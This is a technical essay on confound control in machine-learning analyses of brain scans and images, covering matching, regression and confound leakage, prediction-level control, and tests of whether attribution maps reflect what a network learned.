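Sanchis-Segura and colleagues also trained 12 kinds of classifier to predict sex from the 116 volumes. On held-out people, average accuracy was above 80% with raw volumes and about 60% after the power or residuals correction. Head size alone predicted sex about as well as all the raw volumes together. They concluded that overall size accounts for most of the sex differences in grey matter volume.

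Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023), in *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*, dispute this. From a German population study of 3,298 people, they selected 1,166 so that women and men had almost identical distributions of TIV. A logistic regression on the voxels recognised sex with 92.7% accuracy in this matched sample, compared with 92.2% in a random sample of the same size and 95.8% in the full sample. The loss from matching was therefore no greater than one would expect from having fewer people.

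Over-correction can explain only part of the gap between 60% and 92.7%. By the same rough calculation as before, volumes that could separate the sexes with 69% accuracy at equal head size would give 60% after the residuals correction. The rest of the gap is probably due less to sample size than to the use of 116 regional totals, which discard most of the detail in a scan. The logistic regression still reached 86% when Ebel and colleagues cut their unmatched sample to 347 people. A classifier can be accurate by combining small differences in many voxels, even if no region differs much in total volume. The low accuracy that Sanchis-Segura and colleagues found therefore applies to regional volumes after a particular correction, and it doesn't show that men's and women's brains are hard to tell apart at equal head size.

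Ebel and colleagues also trained classifiers on one region at a time. In the matched sample, the cerebellum alone gave an AUC of 0.95, followed by the thalamus at 0.88 and the frontal pole at 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the whole brain. The results were much the same without matching, but the classifier trained without it used head size. Among women, those with larger heads tended to get less female scores (a correlation of −0.35), and matching almost removed this correlation. So a classifier can stop relying on a confound without much change in which regions are informative.

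### What matching leaves out

Matching has its own drawback, because it discards people. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted sex from the brain scans of 217 people and then kept only 117, chosen to weaken the link between sex and brain size. Accuracy often rose, even though matching had removed a strong clue and nearly half the sample.

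Snoek and colleagues argue that selecting a matched subset removes people who are hard to classify. In a simulated example, which they chose as the most extreme of 1,000, accuracy rose from 59% to 80% after the selection. The classifier misclassified 75% of the people removed, but only 20% of those kept. Snoek and colleagues conclude that this method is not an appropriate way to control for confounds.

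That conclusion is too strong, because the same pattern can arise when matching reveals a real signal. For example, a hypothetical feature C is higher in patients but falls with age. Matching on age mainly removes older patients and younger healthy people. C misclassifies these people, even though it is a good marker at any given age.

But a classifier's accuracy in a matched sample does not apply to everyone, and neither does an explanation of a matched classifier. Wiersch and colleagues' matched classifier correctly classified 92.6% of people in the size-matched test set and 86.7% in the age-matched one.

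### Regression outside cross-validation

Researchers usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on most of the people and testing it on the rest. If they regress out the confound once, using everyone's data before cross-validation, the people in each test set influence the correction. This makes the accuracy look too low, rather than too high as one might expect.

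Suppose a classifier predicts sex, the confound is identical to sex, and a feature is pure noise measured in ten men and ten women. Regressing the confound out of the feature across all 20 people makes the men's and women's averages exactly equal. The researcher then holds out two men and two women for testing. If the eight remaining men happen to average 0.1 above the eight remaining women, the two held-out men must average 0.4 below the two held-out women. The classifier therefore learns that high values indicate a man, although the women have the higher average in the test set.

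Snoek and colleagues found an accuracy of 0% in simulations with 1,000 noise features and a confound perfectly correlated with the target. With real scans, where brain size correlated with sex at about 0.6, accuracy was significantly below chance in many of their analyses, and an explanation of such a classifier would mostly reflect noise.

The remedy is to estimate the regression only from the people in the training set in each round of cross-validation, then apply the same coefficients to the people in the test set. In their data, this gave accuracies above chance but below those of the uncorrected classifier. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which predicted sex from resting brain activity while controlling for brain size and age, also found that cross-validated regression gave a better estimate of accuracy on new data. Wiersch and colleagues already used cross-validated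 regression, so the problem does not explain their 61.8%.

### What regression can't remove, and what it can add

Even a properly cross-validated regression removes only the straight-line effect of the confound on each feature. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) shows that classifiers can learn from the effects that remain. For example, suppose a feature is −1 or 1 in people with small heads and −3 or 3 in people with large heads, with both signs equally common. Its average is zero in both groups, so regression leaves it unchanged. If 80% of men have large heads and 80% of women have small ones, a classifier that predicts "man" when the value is −3 or 3 and "woman" otherwise will be right 80% of the time. A decision tree or a neural network can use this rule, but a linear classifier can't.

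Regression can also add the confound to features that hardly contained it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, call this confound leakage. In an invented example, a classifier has to recognise ADHD from speech, and depression is the confound. Of 20 people with ADHD, 16 are depressed, compared with 4 of 20 controls. The only feature records whether a person makes long pauses (1) or not (0). With or without ADHD, 60% of depressed people and 50% of the others make long pauses.

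With a yes-or-no confound, regression subtracts each group's average:

| Depressed | Long pauses | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 0 | −0.6 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, the feature gives the right diagnosis about 53% of the time. After it, each of the four values occurs only in people with depression or only in people without it, so the feature identifies who is depressed. A decision tree can separate these values and diagnose ADHD with 80% accuracy, although the feature has no relation to ADHD apart from depression. An explanation of the tree would rank long pauses first. Cross-validation doesn't help, because correcting a new person's feature requires knowing whether that person is depressed, and the corrected value then reveals that. A linear classifier would give the feature a weight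 of zero, because the feature's average is the same in people with ADHD and controls.

Hamdan and colleagues studied the extreme case, where the confound is the target itself, in ten public datasets. Correction should then destroy the classifier's accuracy, and it did lower the accuracy of logistic regression. But decision trees improved in eight datasets, while random forests, which combine many trees, and neural networks each improved in seven. In a dataset on bank customers, the AUC of a small tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The corrected features typically correlated at 0.99 with the originals, yet the tree trained on them relied on different features than the original tree did. When the confounds were simulated and weaker, accuracy still rose after correction in half of the datasets for at least one confound strength.

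Leakage occurs with rounded numbers, such as age in whole years, as well as with yes-or-no features. It also occurs with skewed distributions, where subtracting the average can separate groups that used to overlap. Hamdan and colleagues generated 100 skewed features unrelated to the target, used the target as the confound, and trained a random forest on the corrected features. The forest explained 23% of the variance in the target, compared with none when the features were normally distributed. The effect grew with the number of features, which is worrying for brain scans with hundreds of thousands of voxels.

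The researchers also analyzed real speech recordings from 126 people, half with ADHD, using 6,016 features. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.71 without correction and 0.91 after they regressed out a depression score, which correlated at 0.61 with ADHD. The ten most important features before and after the correction did not overlap, and the top features of one forest ranked very low in the other. When the researchers shuffled each feature among the participants before correcting it, so that no real information about ADHD remained, the AUC was still 0.84. Most of the apparent improvement, and probably much of the new ranking, therefore came from the correction itself. Without this test, an analyst could easily conclude that controlling for depression had uncovered ten new markers of ADHD.

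Estimating the regression only in healthy people, as Dukart and colleagues did for age, didn't prevent leakage. The AUC with shuffled features rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

### Checks on a corrected model

A rise in accuracy after correction is a warning sign of leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributed the improvement to leakage. But correction can also legitimately improve predictions by revealing a masked feature such as C, so a rise in accuracy alone doesn't establish leakage.

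The shuffling test separates these explanations better. An analyst shuffles each feature among people, applies the correction, and retrains the classifier, so any accuracy above chance must come from the correction. The test also works for the classifier's explanations, because a feature that still ranks high after shuffling probably owes its rank to the correction. But the test can miss leakage that depends on how a feature and the confound vary together. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, correction raised the explained variance from 29% to 42% although the feature had no real relation to the target, and the shuffling test did not detect the leakage.

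*Confound-leakage* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Hamdan, Love and colleagues, proposed a more direct test for leakage, in which the target is predicted from the part of each feature that the regression subtracts. The paper treats better prediction from this part than from the original features as evidence of leakage. This doesn't follow, because with a single confound the subtracted part is just the confound on a different scale, so the test shows only that the confound predicts the target. The published version largely drops the test.

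A more useful check is to try to predict the confound from the corrected features, using the same kind of classifier as in the main analysis. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* reports this check for sex and recruitment site after each of three corrections. In the ADHD example, a tree would recover depression perfectly from the corrected feature, even though their linear correlation is zero.

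Other checks use the classifier's predictions, including two statistical tests from Spisak (2021). The partial test checks whether predictions still vary with the confound among people with the same target value, and the full test checks whether they still vary with the target among people with the same confound value. Comparing head sizes between correctly and wrongly classified men is a simple version of the partial test, and it reveals the reversed bias after regression.

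An analyst can check whether an explanation reflects a confound by training a second model to predict the confound and comparing the two models' weights. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, predicted grip strength from several kinds of brain scan and explained 54% of its variance, but only 8% after correcting for sex. Before the correction, much of the pattern in the weights for predicting strength also appeared in those for predicting sex, and the two sets correlated at between 0.48 and 0.76, depending on the type of scan.

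Weber and colleagues also reversed the analysis, correcting the scans for grip strength and predicting sex. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 69.3%. Grip strength is a bad control because it is an effect of sex, so the drop is not evidence that the original classifier was spurious.

### Control at the level of predictions

Dinga and colleagues propose controlling for the confound in the model's predictions rather than adjusting the features. The analyst trains the model on the original data, collects its predictions for new people, and measures how much they add to what the confound explains. Suppose the predictions alone explain 50% of the variance in the target, age alone explains 25%, and both together explain 55%. The predictions then add 30 percentage points to what age explains, and the other 20 points they explain could be due to age.

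Controlling for confounders in the model's predictions requires adjusting one variable instead of thousands, and the adjustment can be nonlinear. The model never trains on corrected features, so leakage can't occur. The method can also expose leakage in a model trained on features that were already corrected. In the ADHD example, the tree's predictions are right 80% of the time but add no information once depression is known. Dinga and colleagues report that their method works in real and simulated data even where correcting the features gives false positives.

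However, this method measures the model's performance and does not change its explanation. If the model relies on age, its saliency map will still highlight signs of age. The method may also underestimate how much the features could contribute, because a model trained on confounded data can favour signs of age over weaker signs of disease.

For a linear classifier, the activation pattern described earlier, with the confound held fixed, gives a matching explanation. The pattern uses corrected features, but no classifier is trained on them, so small shifts like the one from 0.5 to 0.4 can't make a feature rank highest.

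## Whether explanation maps respond to the confound at all

Comparing maps with and without control assumes that a map depends on what the network has learned. But attribution methods compute the map from the image as well as the network, so a bright or sharp-edged patch might score highly regardless of how the network uses it. If this effect is strong, a map could highlight a confound that the network ignores, and successful control might barely change the map.

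### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers added a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some pictures and made three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, and in the third set, none did. The researchers trained 25 networks on each training set, using five random splits of the pictures and five sets of starting weights per split.

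The confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and 0.86 when it was absent. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three tests. Balancing the data had controlled for the watermark, so good explanations should differ between the two kinds of network.

The researchers prepared every test picture with and without the watermark and computed maps with five attribution methods, ignoring whether the values were positive or negative. They then divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are as important as the picture's average pixel. The table gives the results for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs.

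| Attribution method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |

(Deconvolution traces the score back to the image and keeps only positive signals at each layer. Gradient SHAP uses averaged gradients to approximate Shapley values, and the last two methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.)

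Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. With it, every method gave the area extra importance in every kind of network, most of all in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave 1.69. Anyone who looked at a single map from a balanced network would see the watermark highlighted and could easily conclude that the network relied on it.

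The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 42% and 72% of the variance in the watermark area's relative importance, depending on the explanation method and the networks compared. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

The second figure understates how much the maps responded, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variance. On watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 10 to 20% of the variance, with LRP-αβ at the top of that range. All five methods also gave the watermark more importance after confounded training. An analyst could therefore detect the effect of controlling for the watermark by comparing hundreds of maps from both kinds of network,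 but not from a single map.

### Inverted colours and lightness

The researchers repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them as well and relied on the watermark as much as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area *less* importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was there.

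The reversal happens, at least for integrated gradients, because the method multiplies a gradient by each pixel's distance from a baseline of zero, or black. A pale pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 2 gets an importance of 1.8. After inversion its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network has a gradient of −2, so its importance falls to 0.2 in magnitude. Bright features therefore seem important partly because the default baseline is black. A different baseline, such as the average picture, might give quite different results.

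A second study used lightness as the confound in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded set, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded set had an AUC of 0.97 on similarly confounded test data and 0.64 on balanced data, a larger drop than with the watermark.

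For four of the methods, lightness received a larger share of importance in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution, the exception, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures when training was confounded and showed no noticeable difference otherwise, as a good method should. But it did not do the same for the watermark, so the lightness result is weak grounds for preferring it.

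### How far the result carries over

Ignoring the signs may have hidden some of the effect of control. Suppose that two watermark pixels each add 1 to a confounded network's "dog" score, while in a balanced network one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. The absolute values add up to 2 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 2 in the confounded network and 0 in the balanced one. A balanced network may also use watermark pixels legitimately, as suppressors that help it recover the part of the animal underneath. Some of the importance assigned to these pixels could therefore correctly describe what the network does.

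The experiment also covers only one kind of control, balancing the training data, and one standard type of network, so it can't show how maps respond to feature-wise regression or adversarial training. A watermark is an unusually conspicuous confound because it has sharp edges, whereas age changes the brain gradually and in many places.

On brain scans, whether a map highlights the right region depends heavily on the attribution method. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks on about 45,000 people's scans from UK Biobank to predict measurements that they had adjusted to depend on a single brain region. When they removed that region from the scans, the networks could predict almost nothing, so a correct map had to highlight it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the scan, consistently found the right regions.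 Layer-wise relevance propagation often highlighted unrelated regions as well, and Grad-CAM, which maps the activity of a late layer, often missed the right region. On everyday photographs, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two.

This is good evidence that some maps of brain scans follow what a network has learned. *Feature salience* didn't test SmoothGrad, so its results can't be fully applied to brain scans. But the methods can disagree about a difference between groups. Siegel and colleagues used one network that predicts age to compare people with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the ventricles more importance in the patients, while SmoothGrad gave the ventricles less. A reported change in a map should at least have the same direction under a second method that has passed this kind of test.

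### Other tests with planted shortcuts

An earlier study found false alarms like those with the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class. Attribution maps revealed the tag and the stripe when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less useful for the blur. The maps also tended to highlight these additions in networks that didn't use them. In an accompanying study of 200 people, those who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of the explanations tested, including SmoothGrad.

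Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all with different starting weights. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a map which kind of network had produced it. For simple synthetic images, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on maps from networks it had never seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some images without the shortcut.

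Both results can be true because Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from maps of 140 networks whose reliance on the shortcut was already known, and a hospital with one diagnostic network has no such set of maps. Still, the experiment shows that reliance on a shortcut can affect the maps more than random differences between networks do.

Newer tests vary how strongly the shortcut is tied to the class. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside a planted patch as the patch became more common in training. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether real concepts lose importance as a network comes to rely on a shortcut instead. On photographs of faces, they gained importance under one method, which imitates the network with a simpler model built from named concepts. The correlation between their importance and the network's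 accuracy on clean pictures was −0.84, when it should have been strongly positive.

### Comparing three networks

The best evidence that explanation maps respond to controlling for a confound comes from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares three networks: the one under investigation, one trained on the same task with more balanced data, and one trained to predict the confound, which is sex in all the experiments. It ranks image regions by their importance to each network, then computes the partial correlation between the first and third rankings with the second held fixed. A high value means that the first network favours regions useful for recognising sex more than the balanced network does.

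In one experiment, the networks had to recognise blond hair, and only 25 of the 5,000 blond people in the training pictures were men. The partial correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. Chest X-rays gave similar values, and Alzheimer's scans with a strong sex imbalance gave 0.89. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays. It became negative for the faces, and the regions behind it moved from the lower face towards the hair.

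Sex remained easy to predict from the latent features as the data became balanced. For the faces, the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. So the maps changed with the networks' reliance on sex, even though the networks still encoded it.

These results are compatible with the watermark experiment, because a bright edge attracts importance in all three networks, and holding the balanced network's ranking fixed removes much of what they share. It doesn't remove everything. Suppose that each ranking is a mixture of the same edges and some noise of its own, so that every pair correlates at *r*. The partial correlation is then

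(*r* − *r*²) / (1 − *r*²) = *r* / (1 + *r*).

If *r* is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.44 without any shortcut. This is the same problem as controlling for an imprecise measure of age. But the expression can't exceed 0.5 when the three rankings are equally noisy, and the values with strong imbalance lay between 0.76 and 0.97. The fall as the data became balanced is also hard to explain by edges, which stayed the same. (The published significance tests are less convincing, because they shuffle regions as if neighbouring regions were independent.)

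Achara and colleagues also used their maps to reduce the influence of the suspected regions. In the faces experiment, this raised one network's accuracy for the worst-served group from 21% to 75%, while maps moved to the wrong place left it at 21% on average. With the X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. The Alzheimer's result may also be unreliable about location, because it relies on Grad-CAM, which often missed the right region in Siegel and colleagues' brain scans.

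### A correlation of 0.99

A map can also stay the same because the network has not been changed. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, trained a network to recognise sex from the brain scans of healthy people, without controlling for head size. It was right 87% of the time. They averaged its saliency maps over the test scans it had classified correctly, then over a subset of 98 of those scans, from men and women with overlapping head sizes. The two averages had a rank correlation of 0.99.

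The network's errors suggest that it relies heavily on head size. Among the third of people with the smallest heads, it recognised 60 of 61 women but only three of nine men. Among the third with the largest heads, it recognised 59 of 60 men but only three of ten women. It must also use other information, since it still did well where men's and women's head sizes overlapped.

The maps agree because the same network produced both, and choosing different test scans doesn't change its weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every scan, so the correlation would be exactly 1 even if the classifier relied only on head size. A deep network's gradients vary between scans, but here the average maps for men and women also correlated at 0.99, which suggests that this correlation hardly depends on who is in the sample.

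The two groups of scans also overlap, since the 98 scans make up about 53% of the roughly 184 that the network classified correctly. Even if the average map for these 98 were completely unrelated to the average map for the rest, but varied as much across the brain, the average map for the 98 would still correlate at about 0.75 with the map for all the correctly classified scans. To find out what head size contributes to the map, the researchers would have to train a second network on people matched for head size and make explanation maps for that network.

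### How much rankings move anyway

Retraining creates the opposite difficulty, because maps also change with the starting weights and the sample of people. Selecting features before training can have a larger effect than either. In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) studied 12,200 people from four datasets. In most of their analyses, each feature measured how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and the 268 regions gave 35,778 pairs. They ranked the pairs by their correlation with a target, such as a test of executive function, divided the ranking into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each group.

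In one dataset, the model trained on the top tenth made predictions that correlated at 0.33 with people's actual executive function. The model trained on the sixth tenth reached 0.31 without using any of the same pairs. On a different dataset, the models from the first and ninth tenths scored 0.14 and 0.13. But the models highlighted different brain networks. Across the study, the patterns from two groups of features shared 13% of their variance on average, and the first and third tenths for executive function shared only 0.5%.

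Because the researchers deliberately kept the groups apart, these figures show how different two equally good explanations can be, rather than how far a ranking would move by chance. The predictions were also weak, and some models did worse than guessing the average score for everyone. Still, the study is directly relevant to confound control, because a cut-off for selecting features can exaggerate a small change, just as a significance threshold can. A feature that falls slightly below the cut-off after control disappears from the map completely, and another replaces it.

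Adkinson and colleagues' results also give some idea of how resampling affects a ranking. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their people, yet membership of the middle groups still changed a good deal. Only 22% as many pairs stayed in the fifth tenth of the ranking in at least five of the ten rounds as stayed in the first tenth. The top of a ranking is therefore fairly stable, but an analyst can learn very little from a feature's movement within the middle.

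### A baseline for judging a change

An analyst can put numbers on the baseline suggested earlier, which compares several ordinary networks with several controlled ones. Suppose that the ordinary networks, trained with different starting weights and samples of people, have maps that correlate with each other at *w*₁ on average, and that the controlled networks have maps that correlate at *w*₂. If control made no difference apart from adding or removing random variation, an ordinary map and a controlled map should correlate at about

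√(*w*₁ × *w*₂).

For example, whether a correlation of 0.70 between an ordinary and a controlled map indicates a change depends on *w*₁ and *w*₂. If they are 0.72 and 0.70, the expected value is 0.71, so there is no sign of a change. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, the expected value is 0.94, so the maps do differ.

Shuffling the labels "ordinary" and "controlled" among the networks gives a significance test. Three networks of each kind are too few, because six networks can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 0.1. Five of each kind allow 126 divisions and a *p*-value as low as 0.008. If all the correlations are close to 1, as in Dibaji and colleagues' study, it helps to first remove what any map of these images would contain, for instance by holding an edge detector's map fixed.

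Different starting weights don't account for side effects of the control procedure itself. For those, the analyst needs a dummy version of the procedure that leaves the confound alone:

1. For matching, train on a random subset of the same size, as Ebel and colleagues did when they compared accuracies.
2. For regression or adversarial training, shuffle age among people with the same diagnosis and control for the shuffled values. They are still related to the diagnosis, but no longer to anything else in the scan.
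3. For partial back-propagation, block the same number of latent features chosen at random. In the HIV study, that would mean comparing the published map with maps that leave out 804 random features.

The comparison should also use the same test images, attribution method and feature-selection rules for both kinds of network, and keep the signs of the attribution scores. Before looking at any maps, the analyst should test both on data where the confound and the target are unrelated. If the ordinary networks lose no accuracy there, they may never have relied on the confound, and a difference between the maps would need another explanation.

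A change that exceeds both the random variation and the effect of the dummy procedure is probably due to controlling for the confound, but the network might have lost useful information along with it. Training another network to predict the confound, as Achara and colleagues did, helps to distinguish removal of the confound from loss of useful information. If the confound is age and the regions that faded are important for predicting it, the change is at least where we would expect it. In Alzheimer's disease even this isn't conclusive, because the effects of the disease overlap so much with those of ageing.
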